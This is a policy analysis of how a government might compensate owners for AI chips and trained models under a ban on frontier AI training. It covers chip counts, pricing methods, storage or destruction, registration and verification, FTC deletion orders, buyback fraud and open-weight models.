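When Australia began buying back guns in 1996, officials knew roughly what each gun was worth but not how many there were. An agency buying back AI chips would have a fairly good count, because a few companies make the chips and a few others own most of them, but it would have more trouble setting prices. In 2026 a year-old chip model was selling for more than its launch price, and a single government rule disrupted the market within days.

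### How many chips exist and who owns them

Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI's growth, estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were in operation. The other 4 million equal slightly less than three months' sales, so most were probably on their way to a data centre or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that only assembles servers. An agency that registered only data centres would miss the chips in those companies' warehouses.

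The total has probably more than doubled since then. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about two-thirds of them from Nvidia. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth has continued, makers will sell about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million by the end of the year. The growth rate can be partly checked against Google's chips, which came to 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 1.94 million expected at 2.5-fold annual growth. The 53 million could be several million too high or too low, and it includes chips that owners have since retired.

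Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If their share stays the same, they will own about 38 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. This is only a rough estimate of the US stock, because it leaves out smaller American owners and includes chips the five companies keep abroad.

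Companies that develop frontier AI often do not own the chips they use. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
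| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of those in operation. The rest did other work, such as choosing advertisements and running other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so if a government tried to save money by buying only the chips that frontier developers use, the two companies could move their training to others.

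#### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI can't name the owners of a significant minority of chips, which it groups as "Other". Nobody has a good count of the small holdings in this group. Smuggled chips are also poorly counted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

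Even these small shares of the world total can represent a lot of computing power. The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States and China could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would be an excellent compliance rate for a gun buyback. But with 53 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 percent would be about 800,000, more than SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. They would probably be scattered over many sites, which would make them harder to use for one large training run. An agency should still set its target as a maximum number of missing chips, because a high percentage traced can still leave a large number missing.

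### What chips sell and rent for

Companies usually buy AI chips in bulk under private contracts, so public price data is patchy. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the homepage of a chip marketplace, listed prices by chip model in August 2026 but describes its quotes as illustrative. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives hourly rents on 7 September from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. The table's last column shows each price divided by the chip's speed relative to an H100, using Nvidia's published figures for 8-bit arithmetic.

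| Chip | Price | Rent per hour | Rent for a full year | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | $9,490 | – | – | $30,100 |
| H100 (2022) | $25,860 | $3.28 | $28,700 | $25,900 |
| H200 | $33,850 | $4.56 | $39,900 | $33,900 |
| B200 | $43,860 | $6.75 | $59,100 | $19,300 |
| GB200 | $67,400 | – | – | $26,700 |

A buyback should set a price for each chip model. H100-equivalents are good for counting computing power, but paying a flat rate for each one would be simple but unfair. An H200 does arithmetic no faster than an H100, yet it costs 31 percent more because it has more memory. A flat rate of $25,900 per H100-equivalent would pay an H200's owner $8,000 too little and a B200's owner about $15,000 too much. Epoch AI warns that its conversions are approximate for this reason.

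A year's rent for an H100 is higher than the chip's price, partly because rent also covers the building, electricity, networking and staff, and perhaps because buyers expect rents to fall. An owner who claimed three years of lost rent at the September rate would ask for about $86,000, more than three times what the chip would sell for.

Rents also change quickly. The H100's rent rose 22 percent in the month to 7 September. In mid-October an index of actual transactions put it at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Officials who relied on advertisements, as Australia's did for guns, could overestimate rents by 29 percent. By late November, sources disagreed about whether rents were rising or falling. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*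 (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and rising, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. An agency would need legal power to demand invoices and rental contracts from the large sellers, because public figures aren't reliable enough to guide billions in spending.

### Write-offs and resale values

Book value seems an easy basis for setting the price, since every large company already calculates it. The software vendor IntuitionLabs reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta now spread the cost of servers over five or six years, and that Amazon cut its estimate of useful life from six years to five for some of its servers in 2025.

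The next table tests those write-offs for an H100 that cost $31,000, the mid-2025 price. It assumes that buyers in August 2026 paid the same for an H100 of any age. They may well have paid less for older ones, so the figures in the last column are maximums.

| Age of the H100 | Book value, five-year write-off | Book value, six-year write-off | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $24,800 | $25,800 | $25,900 |
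| 2 years | $18,600 | $20,700 | $25,900 |
| 3 years | $12,400 | $15,500 | $25,900 |

Book value is about right for a one-year-old chip and much too low for a three-year-old one. Other 2026 figures also put chips above book value. The data firm Silicon Data found that B200s were reselling for 158 percent of their launch price about a year after they first shipped, and that A100s and H100s were worth far more than a three- or five-year write-off implies, according to 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026).

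The gap between book value and market price is widest for the oldest chips. A five-year-old A100 server has a book value of zero under a five-year write-off. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that such servers were selling for up to $82,000 on China's black market in June 2026. A government that paid book value would offer owners nothing for these servers, even though smugglers would buy them.

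Chips also outlast their write-off periods. Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) reports that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure retired three earlier Nvidia models after seven to nine years, while the chips still worked. One American research computing centre replaced only 0.36 percent of its A100s and 0.82 percent of its H100s a year. The cloud company CoreWeave has rented out 2020-generation chips on contracts that run into 2029, according to *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* (Tom's Hardware).

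The case for lower values was stronger a year earlier. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, argued from December 2025 prices that used chips would sell for too little to justify five- or six-year lives. Anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling and staff, so the likely buyers are largely the companies that would be selling. A shortage followed in 2026, and by April customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

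CITP's point about buyers would matter again under a ban, when every owner would want to sell at once. That is a reason to use market prices from before the ban is announced, but it doesn't justify using book value. Market prices are the better basis in a shortage, but in a glut they might fall below book value, and owners would then ask for book value instead. The agency should therefore commit to one method before it knows which is cheaper.

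Resale prices and rents can also move in opposite directions. Barkr, a firm that values chips for lenders, reported in *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) that its resale index was 18 percent higher in March 2026 than in July 2024, although rents had fallen. Officials therefore can't safely estimate one from the other.

### Choosing the reference date

A recent US rule shows how quickly an announcement can distort the evidence. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in other countries, effective 19 November. Within days, sellers were offering thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips, and the president of one marketplace attributed the surge directly to the rule (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Data centres in Asia began looking for American customers, and rents dipped. A ban on training large models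 would affect far more chips.

A government planning to announce a ban in early 2027 could use average transaction prices from May to October 2026. That period ends before the November rule, and averaging would smooth out the monthly swings.

Deciding which chips qualify is harder. If current growth continues, makers will sell nearly 8 million H100-equivalents in November and December 2026, about 15 percent of all those sold by the end of the year. If owners had to have their chips by 31 October to qualify, the government would pay for none of these, even though the buyers had no warning. A fairer rule would cover any chip that an owner had bought or firmly ordered by that date, even if it arrived later. Contracts are easy to backdate, so officials would need to check them against the chip makers' order books.

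### A sample price schedule

The schedule below uses the August prices because no public transaction records cover the whole of May to October. It sets payment at the full price for chips less than a year old, 85 percent for those between one and three years old, and 70 percent for older ones. These percentages are illustrative, since there is little public evidence on how much less buyers pay for older chips of the same model. The schedule doesn't reduce the A100's price for age, because its market price is already that of an old chip.

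| Chip | Under 1 year old | 1–3 years | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | – | – | $9,500 |
| H100 | $25,900 | $22,000 | $18,100 |
| H200 | $33,900 | $28,800 | – |
| B200 | $43,900 | $37,300 | – |
| GB200 | $67,400 | $57,300 | – |

The list wouldn't cover the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, because these have little or no resale market. They made up 27 percent of the computing power that chipmakers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google's chips may soon have an outside price, because Anthropic planned to buy a large number of them in 2026. Until then, the agency would need independent valuations.

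It would also have to decide whether to pay for the rest of the server. Stoa's sample quote for a new server with eight H100s was $243,400, which is $36,500 more than the $206,900 that eight H100s cost at its listed price. Australia's vague rules on spare parts led its gun buyback to purchase five tonnes of machine-gun parts. Vague rules could be a bigger problem in a chip buyback, because data centres contain far more equipment than gun shops do.

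#### A data centre with 100,000 H100s

| Basis | Per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|
| New, at the mid-2025 price | $31,000 | $3.1 billion |
| Two years old, after a five-year write-off | $18,600 | $1.9 billion |
| August 2026 market price | $25,860 | $2.6 billion |
| Two years old, under the sample schedule | $22,000 | $2.2 billion |

The government would save about $300 million on this one site by paying book value instead of the schedule price, and the owner would have good reason to sue for the difference.

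The five big American owners hold 38 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $980 billion at the August H100 price. That is probably too high, because makers sold most of these chips in 2026 and newer chips tend to cost less for the same computing power. At the B200's price of $19,300 per H100-equivalent, the total is about $730 billion. A reasonable range is therefore $700 billion to $1 trillion for the chips alone. Epoch AI puts worldwide spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year, so a full buyback would cost about one year of that spending.

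Nobody could sell 38 million H100-equivalents at these prices, which come from much smaller deals. The figure is what the government would owe if it promised every owner the price of the last sale before the ban.

### Destroy, store or restrict

The government could destroy the chips it buys, store them under seal, or leave them with their owners and pay only for the owners to give up unrestricted use. The table applies each option to the same 100,000 H100s. Under the last option, each chip is assumed to lose a third of its value because its owner can no longer use it to train large models.

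| What the government buys | Payment to owners | Later costs | Can it be undone? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, to destroy | $2.6 billion | Disposal | No | The government may need the chips later |
| Chips, to store under seal | $2.6 billion, less any resale | Warehouses, guards, inspections | Yes | Theft, or a government that breaks the seals |
| Right to unrestricted use | $0.9 billion | Monitoring for as long as the ban lasts | Yes, quickly | Owners or governments evade the limits |

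Destroying the chips also loses the services they would have provided, which the payment doesn't include. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, customers would pay up to $2.4 billion a year to use these chips, much of it for harmless work. Storage loses the same services but allows them to be restored later. Stored chips could lose value, as British Columbia's unsold salmon boats did while the government looked after them. Chips should be easier to look after than boats, though, and they use no electricity while switched off.

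For a short closure, the government could rent the chips and leave them idle. If half of the $2.4 billion covers electricity and other costs the owner would no longer have, idling the site would cost $1.2 billion a year. If the closure lasted more than about two years, buying the chips would be cheaper.

Restricting how chips are used is the cheapest option and lets useful work continue, but it works only if owners can't get around the restriction. In 1996 Australia rejected altering guns because owners could reverse the change within an hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more promising alteration for chips. Inspectors would limit the data flowing in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, while leaving the connections inside the group fast. The group could still run finished models, because answering users' questions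 needs little outside traffic, but the limit would greatly slow training across many groups, which requires constantly exchanging large amounts of data. Engineers could probably set this limit with small changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need access to the building but wouldn't have to see the owner's code.

Another proposal is to add a secure processor that controls what a chip may do, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

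Which option is safe depends on which models already exist. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If no existing model is dangerous, the government may be able to leave the chips in use and limit only training. Once a developer has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, every small cluster able to run it becomes a risk. Storing or destroying the chips then looks much better, although the government would have to collect them from many more owners.

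A government that is unsure whether monitoring will be reliable could start by putting the chips in sealed storage. This costs more than a restriction, but officials can later release the chips if monitoring proves reliable or destroy them if it doesn't.

### Registering and collecting

#### Start with the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend that an agency concentrate on finding chips rather than data centres. Hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and better distributed training, in which separate sites train one model together, will make the size of any single site matter less. The supply chain for chips is narrow enough to monitor. Officials would ask owners to declare their chips. They would then check the declarations against sales records, inspect the sites, and use cameras to make sure the chips don't leave.

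Nvidia has already built part of such a register. In late November 2026 it said that cloud companies outside the United States must install software that checks each chip's identity and location, and that it would share the data with the Commerce Department, according to 凤凰网's *GPU现货积压，租金跌超30%！中国公司合法远程租用位于他国英伟达芯片被堵死* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, well under 1 percent of the world's stock. It may also be possible to fool. Distant servers can check a chip's location by timing its replies, but Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

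The register should list everyone with a claim on a chip, because the company that operates it may not own it outright. Some data centres belong to joint ventures, and lenders often hold the chips as security. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that loan terms at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, three companies that rent out chips, bar the owner from selling its servers in the ordinary course of business. These companies couldn't join a voluntary buyback without their lenders' consent. In a compulsory buyback, the law should specify whether the lender is paid first. Otherwise the money could be stuck in court for years, as it was for some Dutch mink farmers.

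#### Large sites first, but everyone registers at once

The largest sites are the easiest to find. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power use. Intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with 10,000, but it is uncertain whether they could find those with 1,000. A buyback agency could secure the sites with more than 100,000 in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following month, then spend the rest of the 120 days set out in the drafts on smaller ones.

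Collecting from the large sites first would give small owners months to hide their chips. Requiring every owner above the 16-chip threshold to register in the first two weeks would reduce that risk, even if inspectors didn't reach some of them until much later. Anyone who missed the deadline would have to explain why, and the agency could compare the register with distributors' invoices while it was still working through the large sites.

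Small owners may need an amnesty for late or incomplete paperwork, as well as prompt payment and a price that falls after a deadline. The offer also has to compete with smugglers. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. A government probably shouldn't match such prices, because that would reward the trade it wants to stop. But it should expect some owners to prefer them, and it should guard its borders accordingly.

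Unlike Australia's illegal machine guns, chips that left the United States in breach of US export law may be lawful property where they are now, in China. China's government would have to decide whether to pay for them, and if it refused, owners would have little reason to declare them. If the ban is meant to cover every large cluster, paying for these chips may be worth the embarrassment.

#### Proof for other governments

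If the ban rests on an international agreement, each government must also convince its rivals that the chips are out of use. Inspectors from other countries could verify destruction by matching serial numbers to the register, watching the chips being shredded and keeping a signed record. If the chips were stored instead, inspectors would count them, seal the building and return at random times. Both methods use ordinary physical inspection, which Scher and Thiergart say could start immediately if governments allow access.

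Checking what a working chip is doing is much harder. Inspectors could rerun some of an owner's jobs to see whether the records are true, but only in a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Measuring electricity use is less intrusive, but probably wouldn't reliably tell banned training from permitted work if a capable government tried to hide it. Scher and Thiergart judge the task difficult overall and say that most of the methods need years of development, so the option that pays owners least is also the one that depends most on technology that isn't ready.

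A buyback may fail to recover some chips, however much it pays. Barnett thinks governments might refuse to let rivals track chips in military data centres, and that some might stockpile chips if they see a ban coming. Money has little effect on a defence ministry, so recovering these chips would depend on diplomacy. Smuggled chips lack the records that would help investigators find them. Barnett also considers existing chips considerably harder to track than new ones, so each year of sales before a ban adds to the number of hard-to-track chips.

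### Stopping replacement

At current growth, makers are shipping about 120,000 H100-equivalents a day in the last quarter of 2026. If a government bought and destroyed the 100,000-chip data centre, makers would replace its chips within a day. If sales kept growing at the same rate, they would replace all 53 million by about the end of September 2027. Controls on new chips therefore have to come before the first payment.

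New chips are easier to control than existing ones. Barnett thinks governments could track new production as long as it stays concentrated in a few factories. Under his plan, only monitored data centres would receive new chips. A government that bought chips to destroy them would also have to cap or stop production, because otherwise its purchases would create a shortage that new sales would fill.

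Software is harder to control. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing, and owners can install these improvements on chips they already have. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, so software alone accounts for less. Estimates also vary widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. For training, Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold for how much the computing needed to reach a given capability falls each year.

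Suppose a buyback removes 98.5 percent of the world's chips. If the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of *f* each year, then after ln(1 ÷ 0.015) ÷ ln(*f*) years the remaining 1.5 percent can do what the whole stock does today.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Time until the remaining 1.5% matches today's full stock |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.8 years |
| 13-fold | 1.6 years |
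| 60-fold | 1.0 year |

These times are probably too short, because the estimates come from years when thousands of researchers had plenty of chips for experiments. A ban would take away most of the chips and restrict the research. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the buyback's effect would wear off sooner than the ten years over which the US government paid tobacco farmers. Whether it lasts longer would depend mostly on how well governments can limit research into better training methods, which is harder to inspect than a warehouse of chips.

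Better software would also bring new owners into the scheme. If software efficiency improved 13-fold a year, 16 H100s could do after one year what about 200 can do today, and the government would have to lower its threshold and buy from owners who had previously fallen below it. It could discourage them from holding out for a better offer by stating at the start that later payments will never exceed those in the first schedule. There is a limit to how far the government could lower the threshold. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If dangerous models could run on such cards, the government would have to buy the cards from millions of households, most of which bought them to play games.

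## Paying for trained models, which can be copied

When a government buys an AI chip, the seller no longer has it, but the seller of a trained model may still have an identical copy of the file. The government therefore has to pay for something other than the file, such as deletion of every copy or the right to use the model. A model is also harder to price than a chip, because it can lose most of its value within a year.

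### Why handing over the weights proves little

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem". The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, so a copy would fit on a portable drive. A developer normally has many copies, because training spreads the weights over many chips and engineers save versions along the way. Even with tamper-proof records of the whole process, someone could extract the weights from the hardware, and the developer's own staff could do this much more easily than an outsider. A company that had deleted every copy might therefore be unable to prove it.

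A company could also surrender the original model and keep an altered version. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that further training may make such a derivative hard to recognise. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a cryptographic method that helps with part of this problem. It lets someone prove, without revealing the model's weights, that they changed it exactly as instructed. The method doesn't try to rule out that they kept an archived copy of the earlier version.

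### What the government could buy instead

#### Certified deletion

The company would list every copy it holds, delete them all, and have its executives swear that the list was complete. Inspectors could compare the list with storage records and interview the engineers, and the government could reward employees who report a hidden copy. More people would then have to lie to keep a copy hidden, though these measures would not prove that every copy was gone.

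The government could also pay in instalments and stop if a copy turned up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar arrangement between countries, in which the United States would deposit money or other assets with a third party and lose them if it broke a commitment. One of its objections is that any politically feasible deposit may be small compared with the gains from powerful AI. The same problem applies to companies. Suppose a company is still owed $100 million and has a 20 percent chance of being caught with a hidden copy. Its expected loss is $20 million, so a copy worth more than that would be worth keeping, unless executives also feared prison.

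#### Deposit with a custodian

A custodian could hold the weights in case the ban ends. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright law, notes that destroying a model adds little to a permanent ban on using it, except that the decision becomes irreversible. Destruction also wastes all the computing that went into training. If the weights were stored instead, the government could pay the owner for the years of lost use and return the model later, though it might be badly out of date by then.

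A deposit doesn't show that the depositor has no other copy. Custody works better if it starts before the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. The developer can test the model, but nobody can run it outside an approved environment until an oversight body releases the key. This would require suitable chips, and it can't secure models already trained without it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also recommends hardware that keeps weights from being extracted, and says it could help countries verify each other's promises, but doesn't present it as a complete solution.

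#### The right to train and run models

The government could buy the company's right to train or run models above a limit and let the company keep its files. The payment would resemble the one for tobacco quotas, which Congress calculated from past records at a fixed rate per pound. For example, the government might pay $200,000 for every 10²⁴ FLOP of training a company did in the year before the reference date. A company that had used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would receive $100 million. The company would support its claim with invoices and data centre records.

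The rate is hard to choose. Tobacco quota had a market price because the government limited the supply. Nobody has needed a permit to train a large model, so there are no permit sales or rents to show what permission is worth, and $200,000 is an arbitrary figure.

This approach depends on monitoring chips rather than finding files. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic entering and leaving a data centre as short, timestamped codes. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs matched those codes. The design is still schematic, and it checks only whether the operator described the work truthfully, not whether that work was allowed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also looking for physical signs. If chips were secretly doing a second job,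 the declared job would seem unusually slow, or the chips would use more power than it needed.

Monitoring who runs a finished model is harder, because inspectors have to know about every copy in use. Scher and Thiergart see promise in securing the weights so that they can't leave a data centre, and then watching that data centre closely. This could work for a model that has never left its developer's control, but inspectors would again have to trust that no copy already existed elsewhere.

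### Deletion orders without payment

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to delete models without compensating them. Its settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, became final in 2021. The agency alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition for most users without asking and kept photos it had promised to delete. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models developed from its users' photos and videos. The order covered models built even partly with users' facial data, so the company couldn't keep a model by showing that most of the training data was lawful. It had 90 days to comply and had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

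In 2022, WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over a weight-loss app for children. They agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*, and the FTC required them to destroy any models built on data illegally collected from children. The companies may not have had any such models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) that the FTC hadn't alleged that Kurbo had trained any algorithms on the data.

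In its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC went further. It told the company to delete the images from its facial recognition system and the algorithms developed from them, and to direct outside firms to do the same. This matters for AI models because a developer's customers and cloud providers may also have copies, though checking that they have deleted them is much harder than telling them to.

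A more recent case ended in deletion even though the company that held the models wasn't accused of anything. The dating site OkCupid gave 3 million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014. OkCupid settled with the FTC in March 2026. In April, Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted the data and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai didn't answer questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them.

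The FTC may be losing interest in such orders. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

These cases are useful examples of how to word an order, especially one that must cover derivatives and copies held by other firms. They are weak precedents for refusing to pay, because Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid were accused of breaking the law, whereas a ban on frontier AI would affect companies that had trained their models legally. The cases also give little evidence that deletion works, because the FTC relied on the companies' own statements.

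### What a model is worth

Published training costs vary widely. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 model cost about $490 million. DeepSeek said the same year that it had spent about $6 million on an earlier model and another $294,000 turning it into R1. These figures cover the computing for successful training runs and leave out most salaries, failed experiments and data.

A hypothetical model costs $500 million to train. Its developer expects to earn $600 million from it in the first year, after paying for the computing needed to run it. Newer models then take away its customers, so each year it earns a quarter of what it earned the year before. The table shows what the government would pay if it banned the model on the day of its release, a year later or two years later. It ignores interest and assumes that the price of computing stays the same.

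| Basis for the price | At release | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Cost of replacing it, if the computing needed falls 3-fold a year | $500 million | $167 million | $56 million |
| Cost of replacing it, if the computing needed falls 60-fold a year | $500 million | $8 million | $0.1 million |
| Expected remaining income | $800 million | $200 million | $50 million |
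| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The 3-fold and 60-fold rates are the ends of the range that Barnett gives for improvements in training methods.

Training cost is the easiest figure to audit, but it doesn't reflect the model's age. For example, the government would pay the full $500 million training cost of a two-year-old model that could earn only another $50 million. It would also pay more to a company that had trained its model wastefully. Writing the cost down over two or three years would help, but this has the same weakness as book value.

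Replacement cost is closer to what a buyer would pay, since nobody would spend $500 million on a model they could recreate for $167 million. But after one year the two estimates differ by a factor of 20. Both assume that the buyer knows how to train such a model. According to Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, progress in AI comes from careful data selection, good management and technical know-how as well as spending on computing. A company without those advantages would have to spend more.

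Valuing a model by its expected income includes this know-how, but depends on the developer's own forecast. Officials would also have to forecast sales as if there were no ban. If governments stopped companies from training new models, the old ones would go out of date more slowly and might earn more than before. A company shouldn't be able to claim that extra value, because the ban would have created it.

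A reasonable ceiling on compensation is the lower of replacement cost and expected income, since a buyer could build a similar model if that were cheaper than paying for this one's expected earnings. For the year-old model, the ceiling is at most $167 million. The valuation date would matter a great deal, because replacement cost would fall by 30 percent at the slower rate and 74 percent at the faster one over the 120 days that the draft agreements allow for finding chips.

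#### When the price could be nothing

If a company may keep running and selling its model, as the draft agreements would generally allow, the government has no reason to pay for the weights. The company's loss comes from being unable to train a successor. If the government orders the company to delete the model, US law may require payment, but this is uncertain. Musser explains that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection for weights, because they lack the human authorship that copyright requires. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Takings Clause can protect trade secrets.

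A court would ask whether the order had removed all economically beneficial use of the property. If not, it would consider how much value the owner had lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations about the investment, and whether the government's action resembled a classic seizure. In the few existing cases, governments forced companies to disclose secrets, not to delete them. Governments can sometimes take property without paying in an emergency, and US states have more freedom when protecting public health.

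The government should give companies a way to dispute whatever price it chooses. In the Monsanto case, the Supreme Court approved a system that required pesticide companies to arbitrate the value of their secrets before going to court. An appeals court later struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose ingredients and had no means of paying compensation. Musser thinks arbitration makes courts less likely to strike down a whole law or revise the price in an individual case.

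### Models made for the buyback

In August 2022 a man brought 60 parts made on a 3D printer, which can make a gun fire automatically, to a gun buyback in Utica run by New York State's attorney general. The buyback counted each part as an untraceable gun and paid him $350 apiece, or $21,000 in total. He said he wanted to show that buybacks are futile when people can print weapons. The attorney general's office then gave its staff more discretion over prices and required printed guns to be able to fire more than once.

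Models would be even easier to make for this purpose. A training run of 10²² FLOP takes 16 H100s about a week and would cost roughly $7,700 at the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour. If the government paid a flat $100,000 per model, someone could spend $100,000 on 13 small models and claim $1.3 million. They could commit fraud more cheaply by downloading a published model, training it slightly further and claiming payment for a new one. New York's remedy wouldn't help much, because these models would work.

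A reference date before the announcement would exclude models trained in response to it. Developers would have to prove that their models existed by that date. They could do so if they had by then given a third party a fingerprint of each model's file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Dates stored on developers' own computers would be poor evidence because they are easy to change.

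The scheme should also require proof of prior use, such as customer payments or records of internal use. This would exclude most models that nobody wanted. A developer that finished an expensive model just before the ban would need an exception, and could support its claim with invoices for the computing used in training.

A cap on payments to each owner would limit the losses from undetected fraud. It would have to apply to a whole corporate group, or a company could avoid it by dividing its models among subsidiaries. Officials should count a model and all the versions derived from it as one asset. Otherwise a developer could submit the original, a compressed version and 50 specialised versions, and collect 52 payments.

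### Open-weight models

A company can switch off a model that customers use only over the internet, but it can't do this once it has published the weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

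Paying people to delete their copies of a published model would be close to useless. If the government offered $100 a copy and received a million claims, it would spend $100 million, and any claimant could download the file again from someone who had kept it. Others would download it for the first time to claim the $100. The developer also has little left to sell, because publishing the weights ends their protection as a trade secret.

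Developers could withdraw a model's licence, which might persuade law-abiding companies to stop using the model. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) suggests that the ability to withdraw a licence could affect how much a developer owes if a court finds it trained a model unlawfully. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that licence terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. It cites allegations that people used Meta's models for military purposes, though the licence prohibited this.

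Cloud companies are a more practical target. According to an industry letter cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), most people will use the largest open-weight models through specialised cloud providers, which can verify customers, keep records and limit use. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 AI chips for running its Kimi K3 model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also points policymakers to the firms that provide access to models. A government could compensate these firms, which are easy to identify, for cancelled contracts. The payments should be modest because the firms can usually host a different model.

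Controls on cloud companies would miss people who run a model privately. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model without exceeding the 16-chip threshold. They would serve fewer users than a larger cluster, but one user may be enough to cause harm with a dangerous model. Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running such a model after its release. People may also make more private copies if they expect restrictions. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises organisations that depend on open models to keep the weights and the hardware to run them, in case a government or supplier cuts off access.

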